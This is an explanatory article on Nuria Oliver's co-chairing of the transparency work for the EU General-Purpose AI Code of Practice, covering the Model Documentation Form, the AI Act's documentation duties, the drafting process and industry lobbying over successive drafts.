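# Nuria Oliver and the Transparency Chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

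## What was Nuria Oliver appointed to write, and how much control did the chairs have?

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist who directs the ELLIS Alicante foundation, a research institute. Between September 2024 and July 2025, she was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Oliver worked on transparency, which covers what the developer of a large AI model must document about the model and who may see that documentation. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, worked on this as vice-chair, and both signed the Transparency chapter of the final text.

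The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, and a company that builds someone else's model into its own system is a downstream provider. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added the rules in a hurry after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

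### What the Act requires, and why it provides for a code

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four duties. It must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and provide it on request to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these providers) or, through the AI Office, to a member state's regulator. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of those models. All these duties took effect on 2 August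 2025.

The duties in Article 53 are general and don't specify how much detail is enough. In EU product law, the detail usually comes from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up by consensus. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested one. Codes of practice under Article 56 serve in place of a standard until there is one. The idea appears to go back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed codes of conduct. Negotiators then added codes of practice to the Act during the final, closed talks between the EU institutions.

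A provider that signs the Code and keeps to it can cite this to demonstrate compliance, but does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. That presumption requires the regulator to start by assuming that the company complies. The Commission can still find that a signatory of the Code has breached Article 53. Signing nonetheless has considerable practical benefits. The Commission has announced that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way and may receive more requests for information. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the example of xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security and so must demonstrate its compliance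 on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

For a while it was unclear which official act made a code usable in this way. Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could also "approve" a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. In July 2025 the Commission took the view that the adequacy assessment was enough, and the assessments appeared on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the power to approve codes by implementing act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and confer no presumption of conformity. Under the EU AI Act's amended *Article 56*, the Commission makes the adequacy assessment and must take "utmost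 account" of the Board's opinion.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) concerns a different code, which covers labelling duties under another article of the Act.

### Oliver's post

Sources differ on Oliver's title. On 30 September 2024, the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed her as "Co-Chair (Transparency)" of Working Group 1, on "Transparency and copyright-related rules", and Alexander Peukert, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, as "Co-Chair (Copyright)". On the same day, ELLIS Alicante (2024) announced that the Commission had made Oliver, its director, "Chair of the Transparency Working Group", although no such group existed. Oliver and Peukert co-chaired Working Group 1 from the first day, and both signed the covering letter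 in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) for that group. The final text also uses the title "Working Group 1 Co-Chair".

The foundation's version comes close to describing the work. Each co-chair had a vice-chair for the same subject. Bommasani was vice-chair for transparency, and Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was vice-chair for copyright. The two halves of the group also met separately. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the discussion of the second draft for Tuesday 14 January 2025 on transparency and for that Friday on copyright.

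The Act gave little reason to keep transparency and copyright together, since the documentation duties and the copyright duty have different aims and the open-source exemption covers only the documentation duties. The AI Office initially planned to name one chair to coordinate all the working groups' drafts, but it never did. By the third draft, transparency and copyright were in separate documents, and the Commission describes the final Code as "three separately authored chapters". Oliver is therefore responsible for the transparency text but not for the copyright rules. The other three working groups, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote the chapter on safety and security.

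The Commission selected the chairs for expertise and independence, and also sought geographical diversity and gender balance. It cited Oliver's "extensive knowledge in AI transparency", her doctorate from MIT and her "leadership in human-centric AI research". Human-centred AI is the study of systems that model people, interact with them and have to earn their trust, and Oliver had worked on it for 25 years in universities, companies and non-profit organisations. She was also an independent board member of Spain's AI supervisory agency and sat on the panel of experts advising the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. She is not a lawyer, and among the 13 chairs only the two for copyright were.

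ELLIS Alicante is a private non-profit foundation that researches ethical and responsible AI. It belongs to ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories that Oliver co-founded. The regional government of Valencia funded its launch, and ELLIS Alicante also names the Banc Sabadell Foundation, the Balearia Foundation, Intel and Nippon Gases among its funders. Of these, only Intel, a chipmaker, has an obvious stake in AI. None of the funders named here is on the Commission's list of signatories, and the chairs received no pay for their work on the Code. This is reasonable evidence of independence from the companies the chapter addresses, though ELLIS Alicante's list of funders is not exhaustive.

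Six days before the announcement, the MLex journalist Bertuzzi (2024) reported that three members of the European Parliament were questioning how the Commission was choosing the chairs. Most of the 13 people chosen, though not Oliver or Peukert, worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants. The European Commission (2024) invited providers, downstream providers, civil society organisations, rightsholders and academics to apply by 25 August. Companies had to show existing or planned business in the EU, and civil society groups had to show a presence there. Academics could take part from anywhere if they had relevant expertise. The consultation received 427 responses, and nearly 1,000 people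 attended the online opening plenary on 30 September.

After that the work went in rounds:

1. The chairs wrote a draft and the AI Office published it.
2. Participants discussed the draft in online meetings of the working groups, where they could question the chairs and answer live polls.
3. They sent written comments through an online survey, usually within a few weeks.
4. Providers met the chairs in separate workshops, and the AI Office undertook to share the minutes with the other participants.
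5. The chairs summarised the discussions for the plenary, met representatives of the member states, and revised the text.

The pace was very fast. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, and the second draft came out only 35 days after the first.

| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | One document, 36 pages |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | One document, 66 pages |
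| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents: a list of commitments, then transparency, copyright, and safety and security |
| Final version | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters |

The chairs missed Article 56's deadline of 2 May 2025 by almost ten weeks. A later deadline in the same article mattered more, because if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose its own common rules, which might be much more burdensome. The final version appeared 23 days before that second deadline.

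The workshops gave providers better access to the chairs than anyone else had. Other participants relied mainly on written comments and on large online meetings where few of them could speak. This unequal access caused complaints, but it has some basis in the Act. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and downstream providers "may support the process". Providers are also the only companies that can sign, and they know their models best. The objection is that they were helping to write the terms of their own supervision. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry.

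Chairs could also meet anyone they liked. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries, including conference talks and meetings with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face. In the last week of June 2025 Peukert discussed the final version with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland. Oliver does not seem to have published a similar list of who spoke to her about transparency outside the official meetings.

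### Who decided the wording

The chairs wrote the text. Unlike the drafters of a European standard, they did not need consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that many participants rejected. The Commission did not always welcome their drafting either. This is an unusual amount of influence for unpaid outside experts, and the Act hardly provides for it. Article 56 mentions independent experts only among those who may support the process.

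The AI Office had other means of control. It chose the chairs, framed the questions in the first consultation, set the timetable and gave legal advice throughout. On its March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission described the Office's role as "pivotal". The Office also added a box to the second draft, where it suggested that the passages on the meaning of systemic risk might belong in official guidelines instead.

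Some decisions were not the chairs' to make. Article 56 lists the summary of training content among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office wrote the template for that summary itself and asked participants for comments only once. This matters because every provider must fill in and publish the summary, whether or not it has signed the Code. The Commission also kept three questions for its own guidelines: what counts as a general-purpose AI model, who counts as the provider when another company modifies one, and how far the open-source exemption reaches. The Act's annexes already list the minimum contents of the documentation, so Oliver and Bommasani were left to turn those lists into something a company could fill in, and to settle the level of detail and the procedure for sharing it.

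The chairs also could not give their text legal effect, which required providers to sign it and the AI Office and the Board to find it adequate. Neither group held a formal veto over the drafts, and nobody formally voted on the text, but a code that the large providers refused to sign, or that the Commission judged inadequate, would have been of little use. The chairs therefore had good reason to find out beforehand what each side would accept. The first signatures and the adequacy assessments followed within about three weeks of publication, which suggests that they did.

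Critics writing on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) objected in April that academics, many without legal training or experience of standard-setting, were leading an exercise that no procedural rules governed. Their complaint about the rules was fair, since Article 56 contains very little on how to draft a code. But the chairs did present their work to the AI Board's steering group on 27 November 2024, to the full Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament the next day, so the critics overstated their case when they wrote that the work was going ahead without input from the Parliament or oversight from member states. Still, the member states mostly advised and observed, and the national regulators that may one day ask for the documentation had no influence, probably because none was yet operating.

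All the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Until then, outsiders can compare the published drafts of the Transparency chapter to see what changed, but they will seldom be able to tell whether a change came from Oliver, Bommasani, a provider or the AI Office.

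## What does the Transparency chapter require, and how does the Model Documentation Form work?

The Transparency chapter covers only the two documentation duties in Article 53. It contains one commitment, on documentation, and three measures for carrying it out, all in less than two pages. Most of the detail is in the appendix, the Model Documentation Form, a template that lists each item a provider must record and who may receive it. The chairs added the Form in the third draft, where Oliver and colleagues presented it as a way to keep the necessary information "in a single place".

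### The three measures

Measure 1.1 of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires a signatory to have documented at least everything the Form lists by the time it places a model on the EU market. Using the Form is optional, so a company can keep the same information in its own format. It must update the documentation when relevant facts change, for instance when it releases a new version of the same model, and keep the old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market.

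Under Measure 1.2, the signatory must publish contact details, normally on its website, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. When the AI Office asks for an item on the Form, or for other information it needs for its tasks, the signatory must supply the latest version by the deadline in the request. The signatory must also give downstream providers the items meant for them. These providers can ask for more if they need it to understand what the model can and cannot do, or to meet their own duties under the AI Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and at most 14 days, except in "exceptional circumstances", which the chapter doesn't define.

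The right to further information has a considerable weakness, because it does not override the protection of the model provider's trade secrets and confidential business information. A model provider could refuse a request on that ground, and the chapter has no procedure for settling the dispute. The downstream provider's main recourse is to complain to the AI Office that the model provider has infringed the Act.

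Measure 1.3, the shortest, requires signatories to check the quality and integrity of their records, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended alteration. It encourages them to follow established technical standards but names none, and it does not require an outside audit. The pressure to be accurate therefore comes mostly from the Act's fines. Under *Article 91*, every request for information must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

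### Who receives the information, and when

Each item on the Form has three check boxes, for the AI Office, national competent authorities (the member states' regulators under the Act) and downstream providers. A cross means that the item is intended for that recipient. Under the introductory text in the version that the European Commission published with the Code, providers should make the downstream items available "proactively", while authorities get theirs only if the AI Office asks for them.

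A provider therefore does not file the completed Form with anyone, and no authority sees it unless the AI Office asks. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only the items strictly necessary for the authority's work at that time. A routine demand for every provider's full Form would be hard to reconcile with this limit. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request, and the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to send one.

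Under Article 75, a national authority can ask the AI Office for information about a model if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system, such as a program that screens job applicants, without that information. The authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This procedure matters mainly when different companies built the model and the system, because the AI Office itself supervises most systems whose developer also made the model.

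Article 75 doesn't mention the Form's columns. Its wording would allow the AI Office to give national authorities an exact figure where the Form provides for only a range. The national column therefore seems to set what those authorities receive by default, rather than the most they can receive.

The chapter does not specify how a provider should give information to downstream providers, which include any company that intends to integrate the model into an AI system, even if it has not yet bought access. A provider could put the downstream items on a public developer page or supply them under a confidentiality agreement.

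### The items on the Form

The *Model Documentation Form* has eight groups of items. Most of the free-text answers have a recommended length, and these lengths add up to about 3,000 words. The remaining items are mostly numbers, dates, links and tick boxes.

The general information is the provider's legal name, the model's name and public versions, the dates of its first release and its EU release, and any earlier models it is based on. All three recipients get these details, but only the authorities get evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash, which is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.

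Under model properties, all recipients get a description of the architecture in about 20 words and the types of input and output, such as text or images. Only authorities get the design specifications and the reasoning behind them. The AI Office gets the exact number of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), while national authorities and downstream providers learn only which of eight ranges the number falls in. The maximum input size goes to the AI Office and downstream providers, but the maximum output size goes only to downstream providers. There is no obvious reason for this difference, which may be a mistake in the form.

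For distribution and licences, authorities get a list of the channels that offer the model in the EU, with the level of access each gives, and a link to the licence. Downstream providers get a list of the channels open to them and a description of the type of licence. The AI Office and downstream providers, but not national authorities, also get a list of any extras the provider makes available, such as training data or code.

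The items on use include the acceptable use policy, the intended uses and the kinds of AI system that can include the model, and these go to all recipients. A provider may list the uses it restricts or prohibits instead of those it intends. Three other items, on the technical means of integration, the required hardware and the required software, go only to downstream providers.

Only authorities receive the description of the training process. The provider describes the main stages in about 400 words and explains its key design choices in another 200. The Form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trains further on examples of human preferences. That description would fit many large language models, so a provider can probably satisfy the item without revealing much that a competitor could use.

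Downstream providers get three of the data items: the types of data, their provenance and the methods of curation, such as filtering out advertisements. Provenance is a set of tick boxes for categories such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Authorities also receive:

- how the provider obtained and selected the data, including its rights to data from third parties if the public training-content summary doesn't already cover this
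- the amount of data
- its scope, such as subject areas, regions and languages
- methods for detecting unsuitable sources, including child sexual abuse material and unlawfully processed personal data
- methods for dealing with identifiable biases

The Form has no item for naming individual datasets.

Under computational resources, providers report the training time, the number of operations used in training, and how they measured that number. Only authorities see this information, and the AI Office gets more exact figures than national authorities.

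The last group of items covers energy use and is also for authorities only. The provider reports the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. If a hardware or computing supplier has withheld essential information, the provider enters "N/A" and should disclose what is missing. For inference (running the finished model), it reports the number of operations for a sample task of its choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), rather than an energy figure. A footnote explains that this is because energy use during inference depends on more than the model.

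*Article 53* empowers the Commission to set common methods for measuring computation and energy. Until it does, providers describe their own methods, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. The Commission has consulted on how to measure energy use across a model's life, and according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the responses will contribute to a measurement framework for the Act.

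### Where the Form and the Act differ

The Form closely follows the Act's minimum lists, in Annex XI for authorities and Annex XII for downstream providers, but differs from them in at least three ways.

The most important gap is that the Form has no item for how well the model performed on any test, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation". This is probably because Annex XI mentions evaluation results only in its second section, which applies to models with systemic risk and is covered by Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The provider of a less capable model can therefore complete the Form without reporting any test scores. The Act intends the documentation for downstream providers to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but they may have to make a separate request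 under Measure 1.2 to learn about its performance.

The number of parameters is another difference. *Annex XII* lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the minimum contents for downstream providers, but the Form gives them only a range. One model in the 100-billion-to-500-billion range could be five times the size of another, and the top range has no upper limit. The best legal argument for giving only a range is that Article 53 preserves the provider's right to protect trade secrets. The Commission and the AI Board accepted this approach when they found the Code adequate.

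Annex XI also lists the technical means of integration, so the law requires them in the documentation for authorities, but on the Form they go only to downstream providers. This discrepancy probably matters less, because the AI Office can ask for additional information.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider trained a proprietary language model with 73 billion parameters for 70 days on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model would have taken 6 × 7.3×10¹⁰ × 1.5×10¹³, or about 6.6×10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk.

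Suppose also that the provider used 2,800 Nvidia H100 chips and that each drew 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. The training then took 196,000 chip-days and about 5,600 megawatt-hours. The three recipients would get the following:

| Item | AI Office | National authority | Downstream provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3×10¹⁰ | 50B–100B | 50B–100B |
| Amount of training data | 1.5×10¹³ tokens | 2×10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
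| Training computation | 6.6×10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | Nothing |
| Training time | 70 days; 2×10⁵ H100-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training energy | 5.6×10³ MWh | 5.6×10³ MWh | Nothing |
| Categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required software | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The AI Office gets the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation to at least two significant figures, and the training time to at least one. National authorities get the computation as an order of magnitude and the amount of data to at least one significant figure, so 15 trillion tokens can be reported as 20 trillion.

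That order of magnitude is ambiguous because the Form doesn't specify whether to keep the exponent or round to the nearest power of ten. For 6.6×10²⁴, keeping the exponent gives 10²⁴, while rounding gives 10²⁵, the threshold for systemic risk. Keeping the exponent seems the more natural reading, but a national regulator who didn't know which method the provider had used could misjudge the model's legal status.

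National authorities can also infer more than the coarser figures directly show. A regulator could apply the same rule of thumb to the range of parameters and the rounded number of tokens, and estimate the computation at between 4.5×10²⁴ and 1.5×10²⁵ operations. It would also have the energy figure, which is as exact as the AI Office's. A downstream provider has neither the amount of data nor the energy figure, so it can estimate much less.

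### Modified models

Not having a computation figure can affect a downstream provider's legal position. A company that modifies another company's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), may become the provider of the modified model, with its own documentation duties. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Few modifications were that large when the guidelines appeared in July 2025. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data, and can refer to the original model under the Form's item on dependencies.

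For the hypothetical model, a third of the total is about 2.2×10²⁴ operations. But a customer doesn't get the total from the Form. If the customer can't be expected to know the total and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3×10²² operations, which is about 66 times lower. A customer could therefore become a provider because it lacked a number that the original provider had recorded. The customer could request the figure under Measure 1.2 because it needs the figure to work out its duties under the Act, but the original provider might object that it is a trade secret.

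The guidelines do not bind the courts. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Open-source and older models

To qualify for the open-source exemption, providers must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and they must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use.

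The Commission's guidelines interpret these conditions strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it bars commercial use or requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the provider does so only to keep the model secure and makes no commercial gain from it. Providers may offer optional paid support and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

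The provider of the hypothetical model would not need to complete the Form if it released the model on these terms. Anyone could find the exact number of parameters, unlike customers of the closed version. But the provider would no longer have to document the computation or energy used in training, and publishing the parameters would not reveal either. It would still need a copyright policy and a public training-content summary, because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

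Older models have more time. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Confidentiality and public disclosure

*Article 78* of the Act protects the information authorities receive. They must respect trade secrets and other confidential business information, keep the data secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Among other exceptions, they may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, provided a confidentiality arrangement is in place.

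It is less clear how far Article 78 restrains downstream providers. The article addresses public authorities, notified bodies (organisations that assess products against EU rules) and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act. In their introductory note to the chapter, Oliver and Bommasani read it as covering everyone who receives information from the Form, but the notice on the Form mentions only the AI Office and national authorities. A cautious provider would probably put the confidentiality obligation in a contract.

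The Form has no column for the public. Measure 1.2 encourages signatories "to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed, in whole or in part", so a signatory can consider this, publish nothing, and still comply with the Code. Contact details are the only information the chapter requires signatories to publish.

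## What did industry object to, and what changed in the text?

The second of the Code's four published versions had the most detailed requirements for model documentation, and the third dropped much of that detail. Some of the industry lobbying between the two versions dealt directly with documentation, so pressure from companies is a plausible cause of the cuts. But the chairs also had other reasons for the cuts, and most of the companies' complaints concerned copyright, systemic risk or the Code as a whole.

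### The first two drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out its transparency rules in two measures and a table of 15 subjects, most of them from the Act's annexes. The AI Office and national competent authorities shared a column in the table, so they would have received the same information. Most entries were fairly general. For instance, signatories had to describe how they acquired and processed training data and what fraction came from each source, and downstream providers would have received this too. An appendix listed ten elements that every acceptable use policy should contain, from a statement of purpose to the criteria for closing a user's account. Below the table, the chairs asked participants how the Code should provide greater detail.

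The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of 19 December 2024, kept the 15 subjects but listed specific items under each. On request, authorities would have received:

- the identifier of each web crawler that collected training data, the organisation that ran it, and how it treated websites' instructions about crawling
- the names of organisations that managed people who created or labelled data, with the number and location of those workers
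- the share of the data that came from each source
- the number, type, owner and location of the chips used for training
- the mix of energy sources and the estimated emissions from training
- a description of all tests of the model and their results

Before the third draft, the chairs had started to narrow the information that downstream providers would receive. They dropped the share of the data from each source but kept the exact number of parameters, including how many were active when the model ran.

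Neither draft had key performance indicators (KPIs) for transparency, though the second had 16 for copyright. KPIs were specific signs that a signatory was keeping a commitment, such as having a copyright policy in a single approved document. The chairs explained that some KPIs were missing because they had run out of time, so transparency might have gained some later. In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues dropped KPIs from the whole Code and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

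### Objections to the second draft

On 4 February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the planned Code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels. According to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025), he also complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models. This complaint had little to do with documentation, except for models outside the open-source exemption.

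Meta also wrote a confidential lobby paper on the second draft. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Meta calling the draft "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". These objections were to the draft as a whole.

Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU member states arguing, like Meta, that the Code went beyond the scope of the Act. Their more specific complaints concerned chapters other than Transparency. On copyright, they objected that the checks on third-party datasets would "reverse the burden of proof". On systemic risk, they wanted "large-scale, illegal discrimination" moved from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. Google also complained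 to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

In a paper from early 2025, industry lobbyists argued that the transparency and copyright commitments went beyond the Act and that such detailed technical documentation raised confidentiality concerns. Providers had taken their concerns to the chairs even earlier. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which they marked confidential, several of them thanked the chairs for considering their comments on the first draft and recognised "some clarifications" in the second.

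Pressure also came from the other direction. On 17 February Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told one of its committees that "serious concerns" remained about the transparency of training data and downstream companies' access to that information. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported his remarks, which were among the few public criticisms aimed specifically at Oliver's half of Working Group 1. The Commission's political leaders were more concerned about burdens on business. At the AI summit in Paris that month, about a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden".

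### What the third draft cut

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which was easier to complete but required less information. It dropped the items on crawlers, annotation companies, the share of data from each source, the owner and location of the chips, the energy mix and emissions, as well as the appendix on acceptable use policies. Providers no longer had to describe how they dealt with copyrighted material in their training data, and they had to report test results only for models with systemic risk.

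Some of the lost information can still be inferred. The Form no longer includes the number of chips, but it does include the days of training and the total chip-days, and dividing chip-days by days gives the average number of chips in use. A provider that reports 200,000 chip-days over 70 days of training used about 2,900 chips on average.

Oliver and colleagues also limited authorities' requests to "strictly necessary" items in this draft. Under the first two drafts, authorities would have received the information simply "upon request". The new limit appeared four months before the final version, so the protests of spring and summer 2025 can't have caused it.

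These changes gave industry much of what it had asked for. Lobbyists had called for less detail and a closer fit with the Act, and afterwards another lobby paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed the "stronger alignment of the Transparency Section with the AI Act". This sequence is the best evidence that lobbying affected Oliver's text, but it is circumstantial, because the chairs received 336 written submissions on the second draft and did not publish their reasons for each cut.

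There were also good reasons to cut some items. The Act's annexes list a model's energy consumption but not its emissions, and they don't mention the names of crawlers or annotation companies. A chair who wanted the Form to follow the law closely might have removed these items without any lobbying. The copyright rules in the second draft also already required signatories to publish the names of their crawlers. But closer alignment with the Act can't explain the cut to test results, which Article 53 requires from every provider.

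### The Corporate Europe Observatory investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, carried out its investigation with another campaign group, LobbyControl. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobby papers. On 30 April, Euronews (2025) reported their main conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules.

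Much of the report concerns access. The reported list of invitees to the workshops for model providers included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the working group meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. According to the groups' sources, the AI Office did not distribute the minutes of the provider workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

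Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the groups that this "could be seen as a compromise" rather than simple favouritism. In his account, civil society gained a place that the Act did not guarantee, and providers got direct access to the chairs.

The groups also compared the drafts with the lobby papers. Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. Similarly, a commitment to "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets became a commitment to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Both changes match industry demands much more closely than any known change on transparency does. The matches don't prove what caused the changes, because the chairs may have found the companies' legal arguments convincing.

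The report shows that providers had better opportunities to influence the text, but it doesn't trace any change in the model documentation, such as the removal of an item from the Form, to a company's demand. Its findings on access are relevant to Oliver's work because the chairs and vice-chairs led the provider workshops.

The groups also criticised the Commission for hiring the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the process. All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had named Wavestone a partner of the year, Accenture had bought Intellera, and CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest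 but could be a political problem. In June 2025 the campaigners planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

The groups had asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment, but neither had replied by the time they published.

### Pressure before the final version

In late April the press reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, complaining that the Code was too burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The letter came too late to affect the third draft, and its reported demands concerned the Code and the Act as a whole.

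On 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. If they were right, it was even harder for outsiders to see who influenced the last changes than the earlier ones.

Three days later, the chief executives of 46 companies published a letter asking the EU to "stop the clock". The signatories called themselves the European "AI Champions", according to *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that they wanted a two-year delay and objected to the Act's complexity and its effect on European competitiveness. They did not ask for changes to the Transparency chapter, and with a week left before publication, there was little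 time to make any.

Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) reported on 3 July that Google, Meta, the French AI developer Mistral, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and several EU governments had called for the Act to be postponed, partly because the code was unfinished. The Commission published the code on 10 July, which removed that argument for delay but left companies little time to study the text before their duties began.

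### What changed in the final version

The final changes were smaller than those in March, and some made the chapter stricter. The table shows several provisions in all four versions.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data from each source | All recipients | Authorities only | Not included | Not included |
| Names of crawlers and annotation companies | Not specified | Authorities only | Not included | Not included |
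| Emissions from training | Given as an example | Authorities only | Not included | Not included |
| Test results | Authorities only | Authorities only | Only for models with systemic risk | Not in this chapter |
| Limit on authorities' requests | None | None | "Strictly necessary" items | "Strictly necessary" items |
| Time to answer downstream requests | Not specified | Not specified | "Timely" | Normally 14 days at most |
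| How long to keep old documentation | Not specified | Not specified | 10 years after withdrawal from the market | 10 years after release on the market |

The new wording on trade secrets was probably the most useful change for providers. The third draft required signatories to give downstream providers any additional information they needed, subject to confidentiality safeguards. These safeguards mainly concern what recipients do with information once they have it. The final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), made the duty "without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets, which gives a provider a reason to withhold the information entirely. This fits the confidentiality concerns that lobbyists had raised, but the chairs may simply have been copying Article 53, which contains almost the same phrase.

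The final Form also reduced the precision of the figures that national competent authorities get for computation, training time and the amount of data. This too would reassure a company worried about leaks, since fewer regulators would hold its exact figures, but the only evidence linking the change to the lobbying is its subject and timing.

Other changes reduced the work of complying. The third draft required each signatory to put everything on the Form in a document with a set title, while the final version lets signatories keep the information in any format. The retention period is also shorter. A company that sold a model for four years would have had to keep its old documentation for 14 years under the third draft, but only for 10 under the final version. A company that trained a model on its users' data no longer has to name the products the data came from.

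The separate section for models with systemic risk also disappeared, along with the last item on evaluation results. This was partly a reorganisation, because the Safety and Security chapter covers the extra documentation for those models.

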